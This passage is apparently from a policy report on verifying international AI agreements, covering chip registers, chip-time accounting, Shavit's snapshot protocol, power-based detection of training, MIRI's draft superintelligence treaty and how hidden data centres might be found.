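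The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to verify their location. Exporters would also have to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorised use, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously in March 2026, but Feldgoise still called it "proposed" in Tavenner's interview, published at the end of October.

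Industry groups call the tracking requirements burdensome. Nvidia has worried that foreign customers will stop trusting its products, and Chinese authorities have already questioned the security of its chips. Some critics doubt that manufacturers could meet the bill's 180-day deadline, since major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. That argument is less convincing for pings, because the keys are already in the chips and IAPS thinks an update might take as little as six months. Nvidia is developing optional location software, which could help honest owners show where their chips are but would not expose smugglers, who would leave it off.

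### An account kept by one side

BIS can't track most of the world's stock of AI accelerators through export controls. Epoch AI estimates from customs data that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, where export rules don't apply. American rules also give BIS no way to count the chips that China makes for itself. Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. American rules generally permit Chinese companies to rent chips in other countries as well.

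China has not agreed to any of this, so it declares nothing and admits no inspectors to look for diverted chips. Epoch AI notes that selling restricted chips is legal there. Once a smuggled chip is in China, American officials can do little more than investigate how it left. Under a treaty, the importing government would report its own receipts and help trace missing chips. Its figures could then be compared with the exporter's, though the two might still disagree, as they do for most large chemical shipments.

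A treaty would also have to deal with chips already smuggled into China. China's opening inventory should include them, but their owners would have good reason to leave them out, because declaring them would reveal to American investigators which companies had bought them and perhaps who had sold them. Negotiators could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date, although Washington would then have to accept the results of smuggling it has spent years prosecuting. Without an amnesty, several hundred thousand chips could be missing from the register on its first day, and their owners would have to keep hiding them.

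## Accounting for chip time instead of chips

Inspectors can use a register to find out who owns an AI chip and where it is, but they also need to know what the chip has been doing. Researchers have therefore proposed keeping an account of chip time. A chip lasts for years, but its owner can spend each hour of its time only once and can't save any for later. If 1,000 chips stand idle on Monday, their 24,000 chip-hours are gone by Tuesday. Chip time is in this sense a consumable, and inspectors can try to balance it:

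installed chips × time = declared training + declared inference + other work + idle time

"Other work" means anything that isn't AI, such as a climate simulation. An imaginary data centre with 20,000 chips might have these figures for a 30-day month:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| Available | 14,400,000 |
| Declared training | −8,000,000 |
| Declared inference | −4,000,000 |
| Other work | −400,000 |
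| Idle time | −1,500,000 |
| Unexplained | 500,000 |

Suppose the chips are H100s and each delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 40 percent of its full speed. They could have carried out 7.2 × 10^23 operations in the unexplained 500,000 chip-hours. According to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), the most powerful AI systems of that year took about 10^25 operations to train, so the gap equals about 7 percent of one such training run. A gap of this size every month would add up to a full run in 14 months.

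### A significant quantity of chips

The IAEA's significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, however long a thief has had it. An equivalent for chips has to start from the result that an agreement forbids. If the agreement limits training runs to 10^25 operations, and each H100 again delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the forbidden run takes:

10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14 × 86,400 seconds) = about 289,000 chip-days

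The number of chips then depends on how long they can work before anyone notices.

| Time before anyone notices | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,600 |
| 90 days | 3,200 |
| 1 year | 800 |
| 3 years | 260 |

A significant quantity of chips therefore has no fixed size. Hidden centrifuges have the same property, because the separative work they do grows with time. (As training methods improve, the same capability also takes fewer operations, which would shrink every figure in the table.)

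Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gives the general formula:

minimum number of chips = H ÷ (a × T)

H is the limit in operations, a is the number of operations a chip performs in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. By Shavit's figures, 314 H100s could finish a run of almost 10^25 operations in a year. That is well below the 800 in the table because Shavit assumes the chips work at full speed all year, which is the safer assumption for an inspector.

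Frequent checks help only if they are accurate enough. Inspectors who miss 800 diverted chips in January may miss them every month until December, just as a reprocessing plant could lose 150 grams of plutonium a week without setting off an alarm. For an owner with 100,000 chips, a 1 percent error in the yearly account is 365,000 chip-days, which is more than one significant quantity. If the limit were 10^26 operations, the same error would be only about an eighth of a significant quantity. A chip-time account is therefore much better suited to policing very large runs than moderately large ones.

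### How Shavit's protocol works

The balance is only as reliable as the evidence for each entry. Shavit designed a four-part protocol to obtain that evidence for training, and later proposals draw heavily on it.

The chip's firmware, the basic software that controls the hardware, keeps a trace of the chip's work. At random moments it pauses the job and saves a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory to the owner's storage. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it. The firmware also computes a hash, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if anyone altered the snapshot, and saves it where the owner can't change it. Shavit's calculations assume an average of one snapshot per chip every ten days.

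The owner keeps a transcript of each training run. It contains the training data in the order the model received them, the settings, the random starting point and the full weights saved at regular intervals. Training is nearly deterministic, so anyone who followed the transcript on similar hardware should get nearly the same weights.

Inspectors then draw chips at random from the register. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the stored hashes. The owner must produce a transcript that accounts for each snapshot. Refusing to do so arouses suspicion, as it does when a company won't show its books to an auditor.

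Finally, the inspectors test the transcript by repeating parts of the training. They pick a few stretches between consecutive sets of saved weights, re-run them and compare the results with the saved weights. Hardware noise causes small differences, so they accept a close match. Repeating a few stretches takes far less computing than repeating the whole run. The method comes from proof-of-learning, which researchers devised to let developers prove they had trained a particular model.

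If the transcript is genuine, the inspectors can work out how many operations the run took and what data it used. Chips normally keep no trace of past work comparable to the plutonium dust at Tokai, and the snapshots are a way to create one.

A snapshot from early in a run doesn't prove that the run exceeded the limit, because the owner might have stopped before reaching it. Shavit therefore promises detection only for runs of at least twice the chosen threshold. Inspectors can correct for this by setting the threshold at half the real limit.

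Inspectors need to find only one incriminating chip from each forbidden run, so they don't have to examine every chip. Shavit imagines a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a run of about 10^25 operations within 30 days of its end, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 chips a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would take 232 inspectors, compared with the 280 the IAEA had in 2021.

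In Shavit's formula, the number of checks rises in proportion to the world's total computing power. The formula gives about 156,000 checks a year for the 20.2 million H100-equivalents that existed at the end of 2025, and about 390,000 for the end of 2026 if the stock grows 2.5-fold annually. An inspectorate the size of the IAEA's could have handled 156,000 checks a year, but to handle 390,000 it would have to raise the threshold or find a faster way to check a chip.

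Shavit describes the protocol as a high-level design that depends on solving several open problems. The hardest is proving that a transcript is the original record of a run. Nobody had a provably secure method in 2023, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still lists this kind of test as unfinished research. Many existing chips also lack the security features that the snapshots require. Shavit hoped that these chips would gradually matter less, but manufacturers have since sold millions more like them.

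### Separating declared from undeclared work

Baker and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation RAND, place the chip-time balance within a larger system. They divide the inspectors' job into four questions:

- Did the chips really do the work that the owner declared?
- Does that work comply with the rules?
- Did the chips in declared data centres do anything else?
- Are there large groups of undeclared chips elsewhere?

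The balance addresses the third question, but it works only if the first is also answered, because false declarations would conceal other uses of chip time. Answering the fourth requires a register and a search for hidden sites. Baker and colleagues point out that a system is roughly as strong as its weakest answer. An agreement that limited only the number of chips each party owned would require an answer to just the fourth question.

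They chose to account for chips and not for electricity because electricity has too many other uses.

Baker and colleagues describe three ways to compare total chip use with declared use. All of them rely on sensors outside the chip, such as electricity meters on each server.

The simplest method is to count the hours in which chips were active and compare them with the time the declared work should have taken. Inspectors must assume how efficiently the chips ran, which can range from below 1 percent of full speed to around 90 percent. About 50 percent is common in training. Suppose a company honestly declares a run of 10^25 operations that used 289,000 chip-days at 40 percent of full speed. If the inspectors assume 50 percent, they will expect 231,000 chip-days and find 58,000 unexplained, a fifth of the total. If they assume too low an efficiency, they could miss a real gap of similar size.

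Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could help slow operators reach the expected efficiency, perhaps with compensation. Inspectors could also start from better records, since cloud companies already bill customers by the chip-hour. Avellar and Grunewald propose that these companies use these figures to calculate each customer's total operations, and audit customers whose use exceeds a set amount.

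The second way is to estimate the number of operations from the electricity the chips used. Wasil and colleagues thought a data centre's energy use would give a reasonable estimate, though perhaps only good enough to detect large violations. Energy per operation varies with the type of calculation, the temperature and the chip's clock speed. Chips also sometimes repeat a calculation because that is quicker than fetching the earlier result from memory, so they perform more operations than the declared run requires.

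The third is to compare the pattern of power use with the pattern the declared work should produce. This doesn't require a precise estimate of efficiency, but inspectors must know the pattern each kind of work produces on each kind of hardware.

Baker and colleagues recommend interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers in addition to the balance and other technical checks, since large AI projects usually involve hundreds of people. These could start with little preparation, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal they were. Many of the sensors and secure computers needed for the technical checks have yet to be built or tested.

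### Telling training from inference

An account with separate entries for training and inference needs a way to tell them apart. During training, the chips repeatedly process a batch of data and then exchange results, which makes their power use rise and fall at a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (October 2026) models this for a whole data centre. Its illustrative training run has a rhythm of 0.9 cycles per second, while the modelled inference has no such rhythm.

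The next month, Kimpson (2026) published an experiment on real hardware, *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current flowing to a GPU, the type of processor that includes the H100. Kimpson then fitted a detector only to permitted work (inference and idling) so that it would flag anything unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the short stretches of undeclared training, including training that Kimpson had tried to disguise.

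This is the strongest evidence so far that a simple sensor can separate the two uses, but false alarms could be a problem. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 20,000 chips, each with its own detector, would produce about 55,000 false alarms a day. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, though, and inspectors could look for patterns across many chips instead of investigating each alarm. The detector also relies on a recording of the permitted work for comparison, so inspectors would presumably have to supervise the recording to make sure it is genuine.

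Two other papers address different parts of the problem. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (2026) describes a way to look for undeclared computing in the accounts of a national electricity grid. The method checks only whether all the chips are accounted for and leaves checks on declared sites to other methods. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) presents a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record all data entering and leaving a cluster so that inspectors could compare the traffic with the declared work.

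Even a detector that perfectly distinguished training from inference would not always show whether a computation was legal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) considers an agreement that lets people use existing models but bans research to improve them. If all new training were illegal, inspectors would only have to recognise training. Scher thinks most realistic rules would be more complicated, because they would allow some training and prohibit some inference. For instance, a model capable of AI research might do forbidden research through ordinary inference.

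Research can also use too little chip time to show up in the balance. Scher cites a finding that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 operations, for around half of the algorithmic innovations in two leading models. Those operations take 29 chip-days, about a ten-thousandth of the 289,000 in the earlier example, which is too small a gap to detect with any plausible chip-time account.

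Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, adds that reasoning models can gain new capabilities by using more computing during inference, without another training run. An agreement that limited only the chip time spent on training would miss these gains. An overall account of chip time would at least show how much inference an owner was doing, but inspectors would still have to decide how much was too much.

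### Why this is weaker than a mass balance

Inspectors who have counted the chips can calculate the left side of the chip-time equation exactly, since they know how many chip-hours a month contains. But the owner can always make the two sides agree if it is free to choose the figure for idle time. A plutonium plant's operator also keeps the plant's records, but inspectors can check them by weighing the remaining plutonium. Chip time leaves no material to weigh, so each entry on the right side needs its own evidence.

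Electricity meters provide fairly good evidence of idle time, because a working chip draws more power than an idle one. Inspectors can check declared training by re-running parts of it. Baker and colleagues expect that inspectors could check inference in the same way, and more exactly than training, because operators can remove most sources of random variation with little overhead.

The entry for other work is the weakest. Shavit found no straightforward way to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, and would therefore exempt some chips from monitoring at first. Baker and colleagues suggest that owners could move other work to different processors, or that researchers could develop ways to check it by re-running it. Until one of these happens, this entry depends largely on what the owner reports.

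A gap in the records is also permanent. If a meter fails in March, nobody can measure March's chip time in April. At a plutonium plant, inspectors who distrust a reading can often take another sample of the same material.

But a chip-time gap has an upper limit. The IAEA can't say how many centrifuges Iran made after monitoring of the workshops stopped. With chips, inspectors can multiply the number installed by the length of the gap:

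20,000 chips × 7 days = 140,000 chip-days

That is about half a significant quantity for a limit of 10^25 operations. Even if the owner spent the whole week on forbidden training, the run would be only half finished. Negotiators could use this calculation to decide how long an outage to tolerate. For a site with 20,000 chips, the longest tolerable outage would be about 14 days. The calculation works only if nobody has added chips in the meantime.

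The records come from devices that both sides must trust. Plutonium inspectors rely on instruments too, but the quantity of plutonium doesn't depend on which instrument they use, whereas a log exists only because a chip or sensor recorded it at the time. Baker and colleagues judge that the security features in current chips are unlikely to withstand a determined government. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw after a chip has left the factory, and replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

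Separate sensors avoid some of that expense because operators can add them to existing chips. Each government could inspect the sensors' design and take a random sample apart. Someone would still have to make and install the sensors, and the chips' owner would want proof that they weren't being used to spy.

### Finished weights can't be taken back

When inspectors find stolen plutonium, a government can seize it, and the thief no longer has it. Shavit warns that people may copy a forbidden model's weights undetectably. A government that seized a data centre and erased the weights stored there could not know whether other copies remained.

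The timing of detection therefore matters more than it does for nuclear material. Daley writes that a system which detects a run only after somebody has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning". Late discovery can still deter cheating if the penalty is severe, but it can't restore the situation before the run.

Large clusters are easier to see than small ones but leave inspectors much less time to react. A cluster of 20,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in about 14 days, so a monthly inspection could easily come too late. The same run on 3,200 chips would take 90 days, and an inspector who found it after a month would have two months left to stop it.

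Shavit proposes looking for runs well before they reach the limit, but the number of samples needed rises as the threshold falls. To detect runs at a tenth of the limit, inspectors in the ten-million-chip example would have to check about 2.3 million chips a year, which would take some 2,300 inspectors. Continuous sensors look more practical. When undeclared training alternated with declared inference in Kimpson's experiment, the detector's median delay was three seconds. Random inspections could then concentrate on whether the sensors and the register could be trusted.

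### Daley's feedback loop

Continuous monitoring creates a political problem. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, political scientists quoted by Lamberth and Scharre (2023), argue that arms control is hard partly because the openness needed to show compliance can also expose weaknesses to an enemy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, lists this trade-off among the main challenges for AI agreements, along with the burden of proving that something has not happened.

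Daley, the chief AI officer of Western University in Canada, argues that the trade-off can become a loop. The article considers an agreement under which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance. To check the declarations, each side might want to know how many chips the other has, how they are connected, how busy they are and what they are running. This information could also reveal how quickly a country can mobilise its computing power and which data centres do national-security work.

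A government that fears such leaks will restrict what inspectors see. The restrictions leave more doubt about compliance, and domestic opponents of the agreement can use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of leaks. Daley thinks better AI makes this worse, because analysts may later use it to extract secrets from records that seemed harmless when a government handed them over.

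Daley uses the example of the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and they could not determine the right number of inspections scientifically. The treaty that followed did not ban underground tests.

Accounting for chip time inherently involves a similar problem. A monthly total of chip-hours reveals little beyond how much an owner used its chips, but it may arrive after the run has finished. A second-by-second record of power use could give timely warning, but it could also reveal when a laboratory starts, stops and restarts its experiments.

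Several designs try to show compliance without revealing secrets. In Shavit's design, the owner at first hands over only hashes of the training transcripts. The actual data and weights go into a "trusted cluster", a small group of computers that both sides have checked and that has no outside connection. The cluster re-runs parts of the training and reports only whether the checks succeeded.

*If you can't trust, then verify*, an essay posted on LessWrong in August 2026, explains a newer draft by Naci Cankaya that doesn't require the two sides to trust the same chip. In this arrangement, which the essay calls the Glass Perimeter, a passive optical splitter copies everything leaving the data centre to a computer that belongs to the inspecting side. That computer stays on site and may send out only signed hashes, which the operator checks first. The inspecting side then picks outputs at random,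 and computers in a sealed room re-run the work that produced them. Only a signed verdict leaves the room. As with a register of chips, 300 random checks that find nothing wrong give 95 percent confidence that less than 1 percent of the traffic breaks the rules.

The Glass Perimeter is still a proposal. Cankaya designed it mainly for inference, which consists of many separate questions and answers. A training run is harder to divide, and re-running even part of it might tie up the whole data centre. But some related technology is already in use. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the privacy group OpenMined in which security features built into chips kept safety tests of AI models confidential.

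These designs are a good answer, at least in theory, to the fear that inspectors will steal weights or training data. They are less convincing as protection against what outsiders could infer from the pattern of activity. Under the Glass Perimeter, for example, the operator still gives the inspecting side a general description of each input. Daley accepts that a cryptographic protocol can limit what its own messages reveal, but points out that intelligence agencies can combine those messages with satellite images and hiring records. Governments would also still have to decide how much remaining doubt they should tolerate.

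Daley doesn't estimate how much information would leak, and governments have sometimes accepted serious exposure. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, even though the lists could have helped an attacker. The loop is a risk negotiators would have to manage, but Daley presents no evidence that it would defeat every agreement.

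The article itself proposes that governments, companies and independent scientists test monitoring systems together before negotiating positions become fixed. They would measure what each system detects, how quickly it warns and what else it reveals. An international group of scientists did similar work on detecting nuclear tests, and negotiators used its ideas in the 1996 test-ban treaty. That process took two decades, and Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin as separate national exercises without a treaty.

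## A draft agreement that counts chips, and the objections to it

One proposed treaty on AI includes registers, seals, production counts and witnessed destruction. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published the draft in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* in November 2025. They want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) until somebody knows how to do it safely. Their draft has 15 articles, most with notes on historical precedents. They don't expect governments to adopt it soon, and they describe its numbers as best guesses.

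The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, where each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would do the daily work, much as the IAEA does for uranium.

### Sixteen H100s

The draft bans training runs of more than 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs need no permission. The upper limit is low, since developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above it by mid-2025.

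To enforce these limits, inspectors would monitor every "covered chip cluster", meaning any group of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. A company could keep two servers with eight H100s each without reporting them, but a third server in the same building would bring all three under the agreement. Splitting the chips between buildings would not exempt them if they had a fast connection or worked on the same job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the threshold by accident.

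The MIRI researchers chose 16 partly because an owner with so few chips would need a long time to break the ban. They assume that each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, using low-precision arithmetic:

10^22 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10^24 ÷ (16 × 10^15) = 62,500,000 seconds, or about two years

At the lower speed assumed in the chip-time examples, 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the longer run would take five years.

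The draft sets a stricter limit of 10^23 operations for further training of models that existed before the agreement, because many developers have published their models' weights and nobody can recall the copies. But 16 H100s could reach 10^23 operations in about 72 days, so an owner could break this limit without having a covered cluster. The MIRI researchers mention that the threshold for a covered cluster might have to fall to eight H100s, but eight H100s could still reach the limit in less than five months.

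### From the factory to a monitored site

Article V gives each government 120 days to find all covered clusters in its territory and bring them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring. Owners of small clusters would still own their chips, but would have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

Each government would also submit a register of the chips in these clusters, listing their types, locations, connections and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Owners would need permission to move chips, and governments would have to give 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors had certified its destruction. This rule is stricter than the one in the 2015 deal with Iran, which only required an inspector to confirm that a centrifuge had failed.

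The draft's appendix has a slower timetable, in which governments would find clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Finding the smallest covered clusters would take until the second year, long after the 120 days. Starting with the largest makes sense because most chips are in relatively few sites, but the treaty text should probably have deadlines that match the appendix.

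Under Article VI, monitors would follow every new chip from the factory to its declared site. They would start with the plants that make processors and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packed beside the processor in an AI chip. A factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual production, so that no country could build up a large stock and then withdraw from the agreement.

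The chip industry is concentrated enough to make this plausible. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print their finest features. Koopmanschap and Barten count three makers of high-bandwidth memory. But China is developing its own supply chain, so monitors would need access there too. Taiwan's legal status complicates any treaty, so the MIRI researchers suggest copying the arrangement that lets the IAEA inspect Taiwanese nuclear sites.

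They cite the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles (the INF Treaty) as a precedent. For up to thirteen years, inspectors could watch the gates of former missile factories and weigh any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. According to Baker, New START dropped this kind of monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful. It would be more useful for chips, because a few plants make nearly all of them. But monitors would have to work inside the plants, because a worker could carry a chip through the gate in a pocket.

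Article VII covers how installed chips are used, and it relies on the kinds of checks that would support a chip-time account. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would verify that it stayed off. Owners might avoid this by connecting their chips with slow cables. With the training methods of 2025, chips had to exchange far more data for training than for inference, so slow cables would prevent training but still allow inference.

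Many chips might have to stay switched off at first. The MIRI researchers estimated in late 2025 that remote monitoring features secure enough for governments to rely on were two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access.

### Less than three hours to the limit

Consolidation makes chips easier to watch, but they can still train models if the owner expels the inspectors. By the MIRI draft's figures, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could reach the banned 10^24 operations in less than three hours. By comparison, Iran's permitted centrifuges would have needed about 15 months to make enough uranium for one bomb.

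The comparison is a little unfair, because a model trained with just over 10^24 operations would not be the AI equivalent of a bomb. The draft sets its limit well below the level its authors consider dangerous. A run of 10^27 operations at the same site would take about 116 days, which might be long enough for other governments to act. But the amount of warning is uncertain, because nobody knows how many operations a dangerous model would take.

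A country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its covered clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment. This rule is sensible for a country that leaves openly, but a country that had decided to cheat would be unlikely to wait a year. The draft lets members respond to violations with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military strikes. The proposal also mentions stronger precautions, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's clusters.

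Destroying the chips would give more warning time, because a country that had to rebuild both its chips and its factories might need a decade or more. The MIRI researchers chose monitoring instead because they wanted people to keep using existing AI, and they accepted a much shorter warning time.

### The draft's debts to earlier agreements

| Article | Requirement | Closest earlier example | Type of account |
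|---|---|---|---|
| IV | Permission for medium-sized training runs, ban on large ones | Thresholds for chemicals, limits on Iran's enriched uranium | Material |
| V | No reporting of 16 H100s or fewer | Small plants exempt from chemical declarations | Material |
| V | Register, notice of transfers, certified destruction | Tanks, missiles and Iran's stored centrifuges | Equipment |
| VI | Monitoring of new chips from the factory | Iran's rotor tubes, Russia's missiles at Votkinsk | Equipment |
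| VII | Cameras, meters and checks on declared work | IAEA seals and cameras | Both |
| VII | Verified power-off | Iran's stored centrifuges | Equipment |
| VIII and IX | Limits on research, interviews with researchers | None in these cases | Neither |
| X | Inspections of suspected sites | Area searches under the CFE Treaty | Both |
| XV | Removal or disabling of clusters before withdrawal | None in these cases | Equipment |

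The MIRI researchers borrow their thresholds mainly from material accounts and most of their rules for individual chips from equipment accounts. Their precedent for the training limit is a 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. That treaty regulated an activity without counting any input. The balance equation is still useful for production, because the number of chips that leave the factories should equal the number in declared sites, in transit or destroyed, but using a chip does not remove it from the account.

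### A thousandfold range of limits

Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for AI agreements or ways to verify them. The four that specify training limits are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* by Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* by Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human*. The last column below shows how long a hidden site with 10,000 H100s would take to reach each ban threshold if every chip performed 4 × 10^14 operations a second.

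| Proposal | Training banned above | Approval or licence needed above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | 10^24 | 10^22 | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none specified | 29 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 8 years |

A high limit is much easier to enforce because a cheat would need a huge site or a long time to break it, while a much smaller hidden site could break a low limit. But a low limit leaves more room for error about which models are dangerous.

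Miotti and colleagues would also cap a facility's computing speed at 10^19 operations a second, and Aguirre would cap it at 10^20. These speeds correspond to roughly 10,000 and 100,000 H100s at full speed. A facility running at its cap would need about three years to reach 10^27 operations under Miotti and colleagues' proposal and 116 days under Aguirre's. The MIRI draft has no such cap for monitored sites, which is why its largest sites could break the limit so quickly.

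### Which hidden sites can inspectors find?

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into watching known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden sites. They ask which of these tasks stay workable as the threshold for forbidden computing falls.

Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could still monitor known chips, because each chip is already in a monitored site and a lower limit doesn't make it harder to see. They also expect tracking new chips to stay workable while production is concentrated. But they assume, without testing, that the proposed systems are technically sufficient, and they leave out legal and commercial obstacles. Their confidence also depends on drastic fallbacks, such as cutting the power to a site or halting production. These would work, but somebody would have to pay for them.

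Hidden data centres become much harder to find below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 10 MW. A data centre of that size usually needs cooling towers or large water-cooled machinery, although its computers fit into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so one on such a small building would stand out in a satellite photograph. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

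The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer tested a program that recognises data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. The sample had nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the program's real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how often it mistook other buildings for data centres, which would matter a lot in a search of a whole country.

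Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than a program that uses public images could. The MIRI researchers think agencies could probably locate sites as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but call the prospects at 1,000 unclear. Electricity records could help, although a steady load of 10 MW might also come from a factory, a hospital complex or a cryptocurrency mine. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites in the United States alone.

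These estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. An owner could put the chips underground or generate power on site, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. The detection limit in H100-equivalents will also rise as chips improve, because satellites detect heat and buildings rather than computing. If a new chip does twice as much work for the same power, a 10 MW site can hold the equivalent of 20,000 H100s.

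The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections per country each year, with access to suspected sites within 24 hours. But every member of the Executive Council must consent to each inspection. The first members would be the United States and China, so each could block inspections in its own territory. This is a serious weakness because those two countries have the most chips and the most reason to suspect each other.

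### Fewer operations for the same model

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The MIRI researchers used an estimate that the number needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. If a model takes 10^24 operations today, the number after t years is:

10^24 ÷ 3^t

| Years from now | Operations for the same capability | H100s needed to do it in one year |
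|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 79 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10^23 | 26 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10^22 | 3 |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10^22 | 1 |

After a little over four years, anyone could train the model without asking permission, because training it would by then take fewer than 10^22 operations. Sixteen unmonitored H100s could do the training in about a week.

The threefold figure is only a rough guide because it is an average and comes from work that Ho and colleagues published in March 2024, before OpenAI released its first reasoning models. They also estimated that a single invention, the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. A hundredfold reduction takes between six and seven years if the yearly factor is two, and two years if it is ten.

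Nuclear inspectors have much less of this problem. The IAEA's significant quantities can stay the same because the amount of material a bomb needs depends mostly on physics. Better centrifuges and faster chips both reduce the number of machines a cheat needs, but better algorithms also reduce the amount of computation needed, while the work of enriching uranium for a bomb is fixed.

The Coalition Technical Body could respond by lowering the thresholds, and the change could last 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. But each reduction would require inspectors to find smaller clusters, and they already struggle to find sites with 1,000 H100-equivalents. The MIRI draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It bans work on more efficient AI chips too, partly because a site that used less power would be easier to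 hide.

The MIRI researchers estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview them, track their employment and protect whistleblowers. Monitoring that many people is manageable, but about 70,000 attend the main AI conferences, and many of them could presumably contribute to banned research. As the chip-time examples showed, important experiments can also be too small to show up in a chip account. The research ban might slow progress considerably, but it would have to work for as long as the agreement lasted.

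### Is the nuclear comparison misleading?

The AI Frontiers essay *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which denies that AI has any input as excludable as plutonium, makes two further objections. One is that AI is useful almost everywhere, while the most important use of nuclear technology in world politics is the bomb. The other is that even one old nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas the value of AI increases gradually with performance. The essay recommends working through existing institutions and technical standards, as aviation does.

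The point about gradual value is a good one and applies directly to the MIRI draft. Eight kilograms of plutonium is a meaningful limit because it is about enough for a bomb, but nothing special happens at 10^24 operations. The MIRI researchers acknowledge that nobody knows where the dangerous level is, so they set the limit low. This protects against a sudden danger but also bans many harmless models. The essay allows that superintelligence could give its creator a decisive advantage, but calls the idea unproven. Much of the disagreement is therefore about superintelligence rather than chips.

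The essay's argument from excludability is about keeping chips from outsiders. It is weaker against the MIRI draft, which would make China a leading member and put monitors in its factories. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) makes a similar case against relying on American export controls, and adds that better algorithms let Chinese companies do more with less hardware. But it also suggests limits on training computing as one of several layers of control.

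Baker examined whether states could accept the necessary checks and found three main kinds of difficulty: secrecy, cost, and a lack of legal authority and precedent. Governments overcame comparable difficulties in nuclear arms control. For instance, American and Russian inspectors counted the warheads on each other's missiles while soft covers hid the warheads' design. Baker roughly estimated that the direct cost of chip inspections would be no more than states have accepted for nuclear inspections.

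Baker is optimistic provided that researchers first develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing secrets, and that governments start with a limited system they can extend. The IAEA, for example, began with research reactors and gained much stronger powers only after inspectors had missed Iraq's secret programme. Baker also considered only training that needs thousands of specialised chips, so the conclusion no longer applies if algorithmic progress makes dangerous training possible with a few dozen.

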